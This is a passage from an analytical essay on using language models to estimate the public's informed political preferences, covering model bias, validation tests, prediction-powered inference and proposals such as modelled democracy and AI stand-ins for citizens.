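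A model could also treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, which would make the result less surprising. But Törnberg and Schimmel found a weaker version of the same pattern when the asker claimed to work for a conservative or a progressive think tank, which a model is less likely to treat as a role to play. The default stance therefore seems to depend partly on the prompt, so a modeller can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. A modeller who mentions a client's politics in the prompt could shift the estimate without meaning to. However, the study did not test trustee predictions or simulated citizens.

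*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight open models from the Gemma and Qwen families a political quiz in 14 languages and 300 set-ups. Most of the models leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions, but the language, instructions and answer format also strongly affected the scores. When the models had to play someone left-wing on economics and authoritarian on social issues, most did not shift toward authoritarian answers. These models would probably misrepresent the many voters who want both generous pensions and strict sentencing, even with an accurate profile of them.

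Where a developer is based may also matter. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly took the opposite side. Mistral's model changed its stance on 19 of the issues depending on the prompt, and Grok-3-mini on only five. All nine models leaned the same way on eight issues. Comparing the models on those eight would not show whether they agreed because of good evidence or a shared bias.

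### Choosing the answer first

A dishonest modeller can try many models and prompts and publish whichever result suits the client. Suppose informed support for a policy is really 48%, and reasonable set-ups typically miss this by about six points in either direction. A campaign that runs 20 of them and reports the highest result will announce about 59% on average.

The real spread can be much wider. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires in 252 ways. The set-ups differed in the model, the randomness of its answers, the personal details in the prompt and how many questions the model answered at once. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest set-up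 gave 0.24, but making its answers somewhat more random changed the result to −0.18.

Cummins then repeated part of the study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues that introduced silicon sampling. Across the set-ups that gave usable results, the match between simulated and real patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The original study had reported a result equivalent to 0.72. Cummins considers most or all of these set-ups defensible, so a dishonest modeller could skew the result without doing anything that looked wrong.

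Claims about informed preferences are particularly open to this kind of abuse because they are much harder to refute than claims about present opinion, which anyone can check with a poll. When a campaign claims that 59% of the public would support its policy if they understood it, it can attribute a poll showing 40% support to ignorance, and the public may never learn enough to prove the claim wrong.

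Simulated results have already been reported as real public opinion. In 2026, the news site Axios reported that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem. The figure came from a simulation by a company called Aaru, which had interviewed nobody, according to 50+1 (2026), a website that averages polls. *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Axios later added an editor's note. Nothing suggests that Axios meant to mislead anyone. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes how political campaigns are also taking an interest in simulated focus groups.

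A language model's developer has more influence than any campaign, because training that changes the model's default stance affects every estimate made with it. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of trustee predictions could give model providers a good deal of decision-making power.

### Publishing the choices

Transparency is the easiest remedy to adopt. In June 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). Under the amended code, researchers should no longer call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey", and they must disclose how they generated any simulated responses. In *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), an AAPOR task force had already proposed a framework for disclosing AI use.

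These rules would have prevented the confusion over the Aaru figures. Publishing the prompts, briefing and settings would also let critics find a missing fact or try a different discount rate. But critics can only rerun the estimate while the company still offers the same model, and they can't see how training produced the model's default stance. Readers may also learn that the modeller discounted the future at 3% a year, but disclosure gives them no way to tell whether that value judgement was right.

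Readers can't tell from a modeller's published choices which runs the modeller discarded. Cummins therefore recommends preregistration, which means committing to the methods and the standard of success before seeing the results. This works fairly well for surveys of people, because the answers don't exist until someone pays to collect them. But a simulation costs so little that a dishonest modeller could try different set-ups privately, then preregister the one that gives the desired answer.

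Cummins also suggests choosing the set-up that best matches half of a human sample, then testing it on the other half. When Cummins tried this with the two questionnaires, the chosen set-up was almost exactly right on the first half (0.169 against 0.165) but badly wrong on the second (−0.02 against 0.357). The method worked much better on the Argyle study, which had 500 people rather than 85. Using it for informed preferences would require a sample of people who had already become informed.

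### Rival teams and ranges

Teams with opposing politics could each build an estimate. This should help most with the facts and the briefing, because each team has a reason to look for what the other left out. If a team that favours the driver charge and a team that opposes it both find majority support, the city can be more confident that neither team's politics produced the result.

When modellers disagree, it may be hard to find out why. In one experiment, 71 research teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, report that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects than teams against it because they chose different statistical models. Auspurg and Brüderl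 (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reply that the pattern depends on a coding error that in effect excluded four teams. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about their reanalysis, the link with ideology was statistically insignificant in 81 of the 84 versions they tried. In *A lack of robustness in robustness checking*, Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error.

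The link with ideology looks fragile, since it appears only in the original analysis and two close variants. But nobody in this dispute denies that the estimates varied enormously, so teams can disagree widely even if politics is not the reason. A dispute over an informed preference could go the same way, with each side reanalysing the other's work and the city learning nothing more about its driver charge.

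The choice of teams is a value judgement too. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers in the immigration experiment wanted stricter immigration laws, while half wanted looser ones, according to an article in City Journal. If researchers' politics do affect their results, the range of their estimates will be lopsided. Recruiting equal numbers from both sides would help, but would still leave out views that neither side holds. And if both teams use the same few language models, their estimates will share any bias in those models.

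The modeller can also report the whole range of results. Cummins recommends a specification curve, a chart of the results from every reasonable set-up, sorted from smallest to largest. For Chicago, such a chart would show that the winning sales tax depends on the language model, and the city would know not to treat either answer as the residents' informed choice. But someone still has to decide which set-ups are reasonable, and leaving out a few can make a range that crosses 50% look like a solid majority.

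Readers may also mistake the range for a margin of error, which accounts for chance in the selection of respondents. The range shows only how much the language models disagree, and 50+1 argues that their errors are likely to be similar because they draw on much of the same information. In the simulated Korean reactor debates, for example, the real panel's figure lay well outside the range of the six models' estimates.

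## How an estimate could be validated

Nobody has ever observed a fully informed public, so researchers cannot check an estimate of its preferences the way they can check a pre-election poll against the election result. They can only compare the estimate with something that partly resembles informed opinion, such as the views of a few hundred people after a weekend of briefings.

The easiest test is to check whether two methods agree, but it is also the weakest. Correctly predicting the result of a deliberative poll in advance is much better evidence, and probably the best that researchers can collect in quantity. Following people as they learn over years would come closer to measuring what an estimate describes, but the results would be harder to interpret. Researchers could also ask informed people whether they accept the estimates made for them, which is the most direct way to check whether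 an estimate is consistent with their values.

### Agreement between methods

Two methods may agree because both are right or because they share an error. Sturgis found broad agreement between the regression method and a deliberative poll, which is some evidence that both are right, since they usually go wrong for different reasons. Agreement between language models is weaker evidence. In the simulated Shin-Kori debates, all six models ended up on the opposite side from the real panel.

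Disagreement between methods is more informative than agreement. If two methods estimate informed support at 45% and 55%, at least one of them is off by five points or more, and the modeller knows this without observing an informed public.

### Predicting a poll before it happens

To run this test, the modeller fixes the language model, the prompts and the briefing, and publishes a prediction for every question before the participants meet. If the predictions are accurate, the method can predict what people think after one particular course of learning. It might still be wrong about what they would think if they kept learning.

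The predictions also have to beat simple alternatives, such as assuming that nobody changes their mind. That assumption would have been off by only about two points for Shin-Kori, but by 39 points for Republicans' views in Dallas on rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership. A fair set of tests needs polls where opinion barely moved as well as polls where it moved a lot, because language models often predict effects that don't exist, and testing only on large shifts would miss this problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 156 psychology and management studies with simulated participants. The models matched up to 81% of the main effects that the original studies had found, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

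One poll is not much evidence, even if it asks 47 questions. All the answers come from the same participants, who read the same briefing and met the same experts, so one mistake about how people would react to that weekend could make many of the predictions wrong. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and its partners hold these polls regularly, so a modeller could build a track record over several of them.

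### Following people as they learn

Most of the changes in policy views in Dallas faded within ten months. Surveys that follow the same people for many years might show what happens to opinions when people retain what they learn. One such survey is the Dutch LISS panel, which covers politics, values, work and health. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses it to test simulated respondents.

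If a panel survey also measured political knowledge, a modeller could use people's early answers to predict what they would say if they knew more, then check the predictions against the later answers of those who did learn more. Those people would also have aged, changed jobs and lived through the same news as everyone else, so their answers could have changed for other reasons. The modeller would therefore have to predict how far they moved relative to similar people who did not learn more, which is the comparison Sekhon made. Even then, some of them would have learned mainly what their party thinks, and may have changed their answers to match.

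Language models still need to improve at tasks like this. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) had models predict Americans' answers in a 2019 survey from the same people's answers in earlier rounds, which went back to 1986. Accuracy improved with model size on most tasks that involved simulating opinions or behaviour, but it improved more slowly on this one. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so today's best systems may do better. The task also did not single out people who had become better informed, so it is only a rough guide to how well a model would do on the test described here.

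### Asking informed people whether they agree

In an endorsement test, the modeller would predict each participant's informed preferences before a deliberative poll and write down the reasons. After the event, participants would answer the survey first, then see the prediction and say whether it represents them.

Comparing the model's predicted reasons with participants' actual reasons can reveal mistakes that comparing answers alone would miss. Suppose a model predicts that a conservative participant will come to support a universal pension because she needs the money. She does, but because she now thinks society owes something to people who have worked all their lives. The model predicted her answer correctly but for the wrong reason, so it could easily misjudge her view of a policy that would pay her just as much without rewarding anyone's work.

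People tend to accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves, so the test needs a control. Some participants should be shown, without being told, a prediction written for someone else of the same party and age. If 80% endorse their own prediction and 75% endorse a stranger's, the 80% is very little evidence that the predictions are accurate.

Endorsement also can't show that a participant's values stayed the same. Someone whose outlook changed over the weekend might endorse an estimate that they would have rejected, on reflection, a week earlier. Asking participants again some months later would at least show whether they still endorsed the estimate after the mood of the event had passed. Participants can only speak for themselves, so a high rate of endorsement would not show that an estimate for the whole country is right.

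### Wali and Tayyab's protocol

Wali and Tayyab propose a procedure for anyone who wants to use simulated citizens to predict changes of opinion:

1. Run a small deliberative poll on the subject in question.
2. Simulate citizens who match its participants, and give them the same briefing.
3. Compare the changes on each question. The model may match people, overshoot (move the right way but too far), reverse (move the wrong way) or stay rigid (hardly move). If it reverses on questions about political identity, don't use it. If it overshoots substantially, scale its changes down.
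4. Check whether the failures are concentrated in certain kinds of question, since a model that does well on policy could still be wrong about how people see their opponents.

This procedure is valuable because it tests the model on what it is supposed to predict, using real people and the subject the modeller cares about. Most evaluations of simulated citizens only test predictions of opinions that people already hold.

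Scaling down the overshoot is the least convincing part because it assumes that a model exaggerates by about the same factor everywhere. In Wali and Tayyab's own experiments, naming the party in the questions removed most of Gemini's overshoot, so a factor estimated with one wording could be badly wrong with another. The modeller should at least estimate the factor on half of the questions and test it on the rest.

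The four labels also say nothing about where opinions start. A model that begins 15 points too high and then changes by exactly the right amount is a "match", and its estimate of informed support is still 15 points too high. And when people hardly change, the direction of their change is mostly noise. Democrats in Dallas became less hostile by only 0.07 points on an 11-point scale, so a model that moved them slightly the other way would not have made much of a mistake. (GPT-5.1 moved them by 0.37, which is harder to excuse.)

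Following the protocol exactly would also compare models that only read the briefing with people who spent a weekend talking to each other. The organisers could fix this by sending the briefing to a second group of people who don't attend the event.

The protocol requires a deliberative poll, which is the expense that simulation was supposed to avoid. The protocol therefore makes most sense for a modeller who will use the same model many times on one subject, or who wants to extend a small poll to more people.

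### Polls the model has not seen

A model can do well on a past poll by reproducing a memorized result. All six models that Jang and colleagues tested had memorized the Shin-Kori panel's recommendation. The Dallas poll has the same problem, since it took place in 2019 and its data are public.

Hullman and colleagues explain why polls that a model saw in training make a poor test of it. The modeller wants to use the model's success on some polls to predict its success on others. If the model saw only the first set in training, its success rate on that set overstates its success rate on the second. They cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with people. Only one of those studies tested the models on novel scenarios.

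Memorisation doesn't explain every successful prediction. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) used a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023, and found that it predicted the results of papers from 2024 better than those from any other year. However, economists often circulate their papers long before publication, so the training data may have included some of these results. Disguising the names, as Jang and colleagues did, makes recall less likely, but a model may still recognise the case. Testing a model on a poll that has not happened yet avoids the problem entirely, because the results cannot be in its training data.

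### Groups, direction and size

An accurate average can hide large errors about groups. Suppose half the public are Democrats, 70% of whom would support a policy if informed, and half are Republicans, 50% of whom would. A model predicts 90% of individuals correctly, but wrongly counts one in ten Democrats as supporters and one in ten Republicans as opponents. It therefore predicts 80% support among Democrats and 40% among Republicans. Its national estimate of 60% is correct, but it puts the gap between the parties at 40 points instead of 20.

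Checking estimates for separate groups requires many participants. Only 132 of the participants in Dallas were Republicans, which gives a margin of error of eight or nine points on the share of Republicans who support a policy. A poll of that size can detect only large errors in an estimate for one party.

The size of a change needs checking separately from its direction, because a model can exaggerate effects even when they correlate closely with the real ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* simulated an experiment in which people read news-style passages about subjects such as crime and health care before giving their views on government spending. When the open model Qwen was given ordinary demographic profiles, its simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. But the passages moved real people's views on the relevant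 spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, and moved the simulated people's by 0.64.

The same paper shows why a test needs to measure how much answers change on their own. Real people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides 8% of the time. Most of the simulated publics built on Qwen switched sides 15% to 18% of the time when given no new information.

If the system will make predictions about particular people, the test has to check those predictions too. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, warn that most evaluations compare only the overall distribution of answers, which a model can get right without being able to predict what any particular person thinks. In Wali and Tayyab's study, when a Dallas participant and the GPT-5.1 version of that participant both changed their answer to a statement about the other party,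 they moved in opposite directions slightly more than half the time on average, which is about what chance would produce.

### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Once a real deliberative poll exists, the modeller can use it to correct the simulation as well as to test it. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large set of predictions with a small set of real answers. The modeller simulates a large number of citizens, and also simulates each person in the real sample to see how far off the predictions are. The corrected estimate is the simulation's average plus the average gap between human and simulated answers in the sample:

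$$\hat\mu = \bar f_N + (\bar y - \bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar f_N$ is the average answer in the large simulated group. For the people in the real sample, $\bar y$ is the average of their own answers and $\bar f_n$ is the average of the answers simulated for them. If the simulation is biased by the same amount in both groups, the bias cancels. Estimating an informed preference this way requires real answers that people gave after learning about the issue.

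In a hypothetical example, a modeller simulates 10,000 citizens who have read a briefing, and 62% of them support a policy. Then 400 real people attend a deliberative poll with the same briefing. The simulation predicts that 60% of these 400 will support the policy, but only 52% do. That prediction is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the public is 62 − 8 = 54%.

Whether this is better than simply reporting 52% depends on how much the simulation's errors vary from person to person. With 10,000 simulated citizens, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 real people, and the standard error is approximately

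$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y - f)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of real people, $y$ is a person's real answer and $f$ is the simulated one, with support counted as 1 and opposition as 0. Suppose the simulation and the person disagree in 37% of cases. The difference $y - f$ is then 1 or −1 for 37% of people and 0 for the rest. Its average is −0.08, so its variance is 0.37 − 0.08² ≈ 0.364, and the standard error is about 3.0 points. The real answers of the 400 people alone would give a standard error of 2.5 points, so adding the simulation makes the estimate less precise, even though it was right about 63% of people and guessing would have been right about half the time. If they disagree in only 15% of cases, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points. The simulation helps only when its errors vary less than the real answers do, which in this example means disagreeing with fewer than about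 a quarter of people.

A tuned version of the method reduces the harm from a poor simulation by giving it less weight:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_N - \bar f_n\big)$$

In the example this is 52 + 2$\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. The method chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises the estimated variance:

| | Weight on the simulation | Estimate | Standard error |
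|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people alone | 0 | 52% | 2.5 points |
| 37% disagreement, untuned | 1 | 54% | 3.0 points |
| 37% disagreement, tuned | 0.26 | 52.5% | 2.4 points |
| 15% disagreement, untuned | 1 | 54% | 1.9 points |
| 15% disagreement, tuned | 0.72 | 53.4% | 1.8 points |

The tuned estimate is as precise as a deliberative poll of 800 people with 15% disagreement, and one of about 430 with 37%. This fits the rule of thumb that *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives, which is that the method reduces the number of people needed by roughly the share of the variation in their answers that the model explains. The simulation explains half of the variation with 15% disagreement and 7% with 37%. The 37% case is more realistic because it implies a correlation of 0.26 between simulated and real answers, about what GPT-5 mini achieved for Europeans' attitudes.

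### How much the correction helps in practice

Researchers have applied the method to ordinary survey answers, and the gains from language models have been small. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used small models to estimate Americans' average calorie intake and their answers to two opinion questions, with 100 real answers for each. Without correction, the estimates were off by 35% to 86% on average, depending on the simulation method. The untuned correction removed most of this error but left the estimates less precise than those from the 100 people alone, equivalent to losing a third or more of the sample. Using the tuned correction was equivalent to surveying up to 14 more people about calorie intake, but only one to three more about whether Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions.

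*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on 83 questions about Americans' opinions and health, using census records for more than three million people as the large group. The best language models added just under 3% to the effective size of the sample. That gain would have made the 526 participants in Dallas as informative as about 541. Conventional machine learning, trained on other people's real answers, added 7% to 12%.

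Language models have one advantage in estimating informed preferences: conventional methods need to learn from many earlier answers, and a new briefing has none. Wei and Zhu found that, on a question about people's own health, GPT-5-mini predicted answers about as well as a conventional method trained on roughly 1,000 people, more than most deliberative polls recruit.

On many questions a model doesn't help. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found that the best weight on the simulation was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in a large political survey. On divisive subjects such as Ukraine and Gaza, the model often gave nearly everyone the same answer, and a constant prediction adds no precision even if it is right about most people.

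Their solution is to collect more human answers on the questions where the model is least useful. They trained a second model to predict from a question's wording how much uncertainty the simulation would leave, and used its predictions to divide the human respondents among the questions. If one question leaves four times as much variance as another and both matter equally, it should get twice as many people. Together with the tuned correction, this cut the average squared error by 10% to 11%, and most of the gain came from the reallocation. The organisers of a deliberative poll could similarly assign more groups to the topics that the simulation predicts poorly.

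The correction only fixes the average for the group the real sample represents. If people who are easy to persuade are more likely to attend a deliberative poll, the corrected estimate will make the public look easier to persuade than it is. The correction can also make estimates for smaller groups worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one national correction to calorie intake, the error shrank for six of the seven groups they examined but grew from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A separate correction for each group would avoid this but requires enough real people in every group. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate a model's bias reliably would be just as happy using those answers alone. With gains of about 3%, the researcher often will be.

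### Whether it was the right information

Even a perfect record of predictions would not show whether the modeller had chosen the right information. In the invented city, informed support for the driver charge was 55% when residents had not learned that it would cost each car commuter about $500 a year, and 48% when they had. A good enough simulation would predict both figures. If the city's briefing left out the $500, a deliberative poll using that briefing would confirm the 55%, and prediction-powered inference would move a faulty simulation's estimate towards it. The participants might well endorse that figure too, because they would not have heard about the cost.

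The city could give different briefings to randomly chosen groups to find out how much the choice of briefing affects support. If every briefing that anyone seriously proposes leads to majority support, the city doesn't need to decide which one is best. If some do and others don't, somebody has to argue that residents ought to know about the $500 before their opinion counts as informed. That seems clearly right here, but it is a judgement about what matters to the decision, and the accuracy of the predictions is no evidence for or against it.

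## Proposals to decide elections and policy by estimated preferences

Even with a reliable estimate of informed preferences, a government would still have to decide how much weight to give it. Officials could read it as advice, and newspapers could print it beside ordinary polls. A model could also take part in a decision in place of a citizen who cannot attend. Under the most radical proposal, modelled democracy, the estimate would determine who wins an election.

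Errors matter more when the estimate has more authority. A council can ignore bad advice, but if an estimate decides an election, the losing side has to live with the result for years.

### Advice and published figures

Suppose a survey finds that 45% of a city's residents support higher water bills to pay for new pipes, and a model estimates that 55% would if they were informed. The council could send every household the relevant facts and then poll residents again. If support rises to about 55%, residents have accepted the plan themselves and the council no longer needs the estimate. If support hardly changes, either few people read the facts or the estimate was wrong, and the council has lost little by finding out. This is probably the safest use of an estimate, because it gives officials a reason to inform the public.

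In Rountree and Gastil's example, an official facing a new virus has no time to inform citizens with leaflets. An estimate would be most useful in such an emergency, but models have the least data about new events. *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (Wihbey, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 underestimated American support for Ukraine after the 2022 invasion. The model also failed to predict that liberals would favour US involvement, presumably because its training data came from before the war.

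If a newspaper printed estimated informed support beside reported support, readers might wonder which facts explain the gap. But publishing an estimate can change the opinions that later polls measure. Wihbey imagines a series of simulated polls, blended with real ones, in which a new challenger does badly. The challenger then gets less coverage, voters take more interest in the incumbent, and the effect reinforces itself.

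The same thing could happen to an estimate of informed preferences. Suppose a model always estimates informed support at five points above current support, although learning the facts would change nobody's mind. Current support is 45%, so the first published estimate is 50%. If each publication moves support a tenth of the way towards the latest estimate, support rises by half a point each time and reaches 50% after ten publications. The first estimate now looks correct, and the next one is 55%.

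Language models could strengthen this loop, since people form opinions partly by talking to them, and developers train later models on what people write. Wihbey argues that trying to match AI to human preferences becomes circular if AI has already shaped those preferences. Researchers could at least measure the effect of publishing an estimate by showing it to a random half of a survey sample before asking everyone for their views.

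### Stand-ins for absent citizens

In an election, voters have to choose between whole programmes, even if they like some policies from each. In 2018, César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which each citizen could train a software agent to express their preferences on individual policies, and perhaps to vote on their behalf. Gudiño-Rosero used language models to predict Brazilians' policy choices more accurately than a rule based on party lines did, but thinks such models are not ready for a full system of this kind.

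Such an agent would normally make delegate predictions, so it would carry a citizen's mistakes into many more decisions. It could read every bill, which the citizen would never do, but to use that information it would have to predict how the citizen would react to it, which is much harder than predicting their current opinions.

Jarrett and colleagues, who judge a stand-in by whether the group's decision turns out equally well, measure how far it falls short with

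$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega_{\text{person}})\big],\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega_{\text{stand-in}})\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the decision procedure, $\omega$ is the outcome it produces, $Q$ scores how good that outcome is for each participant, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two sets of average scores. Because the formula takes the maximum, a stand-in has to do well under every procedure and scoring rule considered.

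Their experiment used records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 Britons. The researchers replaced one person's criticism of the draft consensus statement, or everyone's, with criticism from AI stand-ins. The language model that had drafted the statement then revised it. The revised statement scored about as well as the original when the stand-ins were fine-tuned, but was clearly worse when they were not.

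When a larger language model compared the revised statements, the quality of the stand-in mattered much less if it replaced only one person. The researchers suspect that the drafting model ignores unusual criticisms. Judging stand-ins by outcomes therefore has a weakness, because if a procedure ignores someone with unusual views, even a terrible stand-in for that person will leave the outcome unchanged. The scores also came from a model that predicts how much people would agree with a statement, not from the participants. Jarrett and colleagues say they built the stand-ins for simulation and do not advocate using them to replace human accountability.

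People seem fairly willing to accept such an agent when the stakes are low. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among priorities for AI policy. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they themselves joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They considered the first two about equally fair. However, no participants held a discussion with other people, and they split evenly when asked to compare such a discussion with being represented by an agent.

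Equal representation is harder to achieve. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent moved the final budget closer to its owner's wishes if the owner told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. Agents using Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those using Mistral Large the least. Citizens with a better model or a pushier prompt could therefore get more than their share of influence. Rules on message length would reduce one of these advantages, and giving everyone the same model would reduce another, but a single model would also give one company a role in every citizen's representation.

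Citizens would also need to tell a good agent from a bad one. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where agents already deliberate on people's behalf. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites experiments in which people could pass their votes to someone they trusted. Groups that did this performed worse than groups in which everyone voted or people could abstain, partly because participants struggled to judge who would be a good delegate. An AI agent has one advantage over a human delegate, because its owner can test it on choices the owner has already made.

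### How modelled democracy would work

Ahlstrom-Vij's modelled democracy would turn the regression method into an electoral system:

1. Each voter has an in-depth interview in place of casting a ballot, and says which option they prefer.
2. The interviewer also records traits such as age, income and party identity, and gives the voter a political knowledge quiz.
3. Statisticians estimate each voter's informed preference from all the answers, and the option with the highest average support wins.

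By his own estimates, Remain would have won the 2016 EU referendum under this system.

Interviewing 30 million voters for an hour each would take about 17,000 interviewers working full time for a year. Ahlstrom-Vij advises against using the system where fewer than about 1,000 people vote, because the model would have too little data.

The philosopher Jason Brennan briefly describes a similar approach, which he calls "government by simulated oracle". According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Brennan classes it as epistocracy, meaning rule by the knowledgeable. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks this is a mistake because everyone takes part and the model estimates the public's own preferences.

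The two justifications could lead to different systems. Brennan holds that people have a right not to be subject to important decisions made by incompetent voters. If competence is all that matters, statisticians should adjust for income or party only when this improves decisions. But they have to adjust for these traits even when this makes decisions worse if the aim is to find out what each voter would prefer.

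### Whether everyone keeps an equal vote

David Estlund argues that a political arrangement is legitimate only if nobody has a reasonable objection to it. He uses this requirement against John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. His "demographic objection" is that educated people may share biases because they are wealthier, whiter or more privileged, so others can reasonably doubt that they would rule better. Brennan has proposed restricting political power to citizens who can show that they are competent, and he accepts that his proposal fails Estlund's requirement.

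Ahlstrom-Vij answers that modelled democracy does not take the vote away from anyone. It also adjusts for wealth, race and similar traits, so it does not assume that a poor voter would think like a rich one once informed. This is an improvement on Mill, and the final average gives every person's estimated preference the same weight.

But people's answers do not have equal influence on that average. Consider a single group of similar voters, and suppose the model uses a straight line to relate support to knowledge. A person's answer is then worth

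$$w_i = 1 + \frac{(1-\bar k)(k_i-\bar k)}{\mathrm{Var}(k)}$$

ordinary votes, where $k_i$ is their quiz score from 0 to 1, $\bar k$ is the average score and $\mathrm{Var}(k)$ is the variance of the scores. If a third of the group scores 0, a third 0.5 and a third 1, the weights are:

| Quiz score | Ordinary votes the answer is worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 |

Because of the negative weight, a policy's estimated informed support can fall when more of the least informed voters support it. Suppose 3,000 voters are divided equally into low, middle and high scorers, whose support for a policy is 40%, 50% and 60%. Reported support is 50% and estimated informed support is 60%. If 100 low scorers switch from No to Yes, reported support rises to 53.3%, but estimated informed support falls to 58.3% because knowledge now appears to have less effect on opinion. A logistic curve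 gives almost the same figures. Adding more traits would change the weights but would not generally make them equal.

A voter with little education could reasonably object to this. She is invited to take part, but her support for a policy may count against it. If the statisticians estimate the effect of knowledge separately for each group, the estimate of how knowledge would change poor people's votes at least comes from other poor people. If they estimate a single effect for all groups, as Ahlstrom-Vij seems to have done for the referendum, well-informed people in one group also affect the votes estimated for the others. He could reply that a good estimate has to work this way, since informed people's answers are better evidence of informed preferences. That is a fair defence of the statistics, but it does not show that voters have equal power.

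### Whether the altered vote is still one's own

A voter could accept the statistics and still object that the estimated vote is not their own. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people's informed preferences are their real ones. He imagines a voter who chooses an economic policy that cuts immigration, wrongly believing that this will help the economy. On discovering the mistake, the voter would regret their own vote more deeply than a stranger's vote for the same policy. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the extra regret makes sense only if the voter acted against what they really preferred all along.

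People could also feel worse about their own bad choices simply because they are responsible for them. A driver who takes a wrong turn and hits someone regrets it more than a bystander does, whatever the driver preferred. The argument is still persuasive when a voter has plainly misunderstood what a policy would do, but it is about someone who has learned the truth and changed their mind. The model only estimates that people like this voter probably would. Some of them would still want less immigration after learning the same facts, so they would have nothing to regret.

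Correcting people's votes also looks paternalistic. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that objections to paternalism are strongest when a choice affects only the person making it, as with wearing a seat belt, while a vote affects everyone. This is a reason to care about the quality of other people's votes, but the model's correction could still be wrong for any particular voter.

An election system could meet the objection by showing each voter their estimated informed vote, along with the facts behind it, and letting them accept or reject it. The vote would then clearly be theirs. But the estimate would become advice, and people who had no time to read the facts would remain uninformed.

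Voters also have to accept the outcome. Ahlstrom-Vij cites Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to comply with laws if they feel heard, even when they did not get their way, and he expects long interviews to have this effect. They might, but not for members of a protest movement that won a majority of the reported votes and lost the modelled election. Those members would learn that the authorities had listened to their preferences and then used estimated ones to decide the result.

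### Keeping language models out of formal decisions

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) judges language models against six purposes of democracy: treating people as equals, authorising those in power and holding them to account, giving citizens a chance to take part in public life, settling conflicts peacefully, letting people change one another's minds, and drawing on what many people know. It concludes that language models should be kept well away from formal decisions.

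Their main reason is that the people who lose need a procedure for settling conflicts that is fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. The losing side in a majority vote can see how the count produced the result. But a language model's reasoning is opaque, its answer may change if someone runs it again, and an attacker may be able to steer it with hidden instructions. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on AI-written consensus statements and found that whether the attacks succeeded depended on the balance of opinion and the attack's rhetorical style.

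This argument is weaker against modelled democracy, because anyone with the data could rerun a published regression. But the data include people's votes, incomes and religions, so the authorities could not simply publish them. A regression with 67 estimated numbers is also much harder for most people to follow than a count of ballots.

Lazar and Manuali have further objections that apply even to AI representatives that predict perfectly. They argue that citizens do not develop civic virtues by leaving politics to an agent. Projects like those of Gudiño and Jarrett also treat people's preferences as fixed, although repeated consultation could solve this. More seriously, the people involved never meet anyone who disagrees with them, so nobody has a chance to persuade them. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after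 an agent had spoken for them, compared with 15.4 when they joined the discussion themselves. This suggests that people can still change their views when an agent represents them, but everyone they heard from in the study was simulated.

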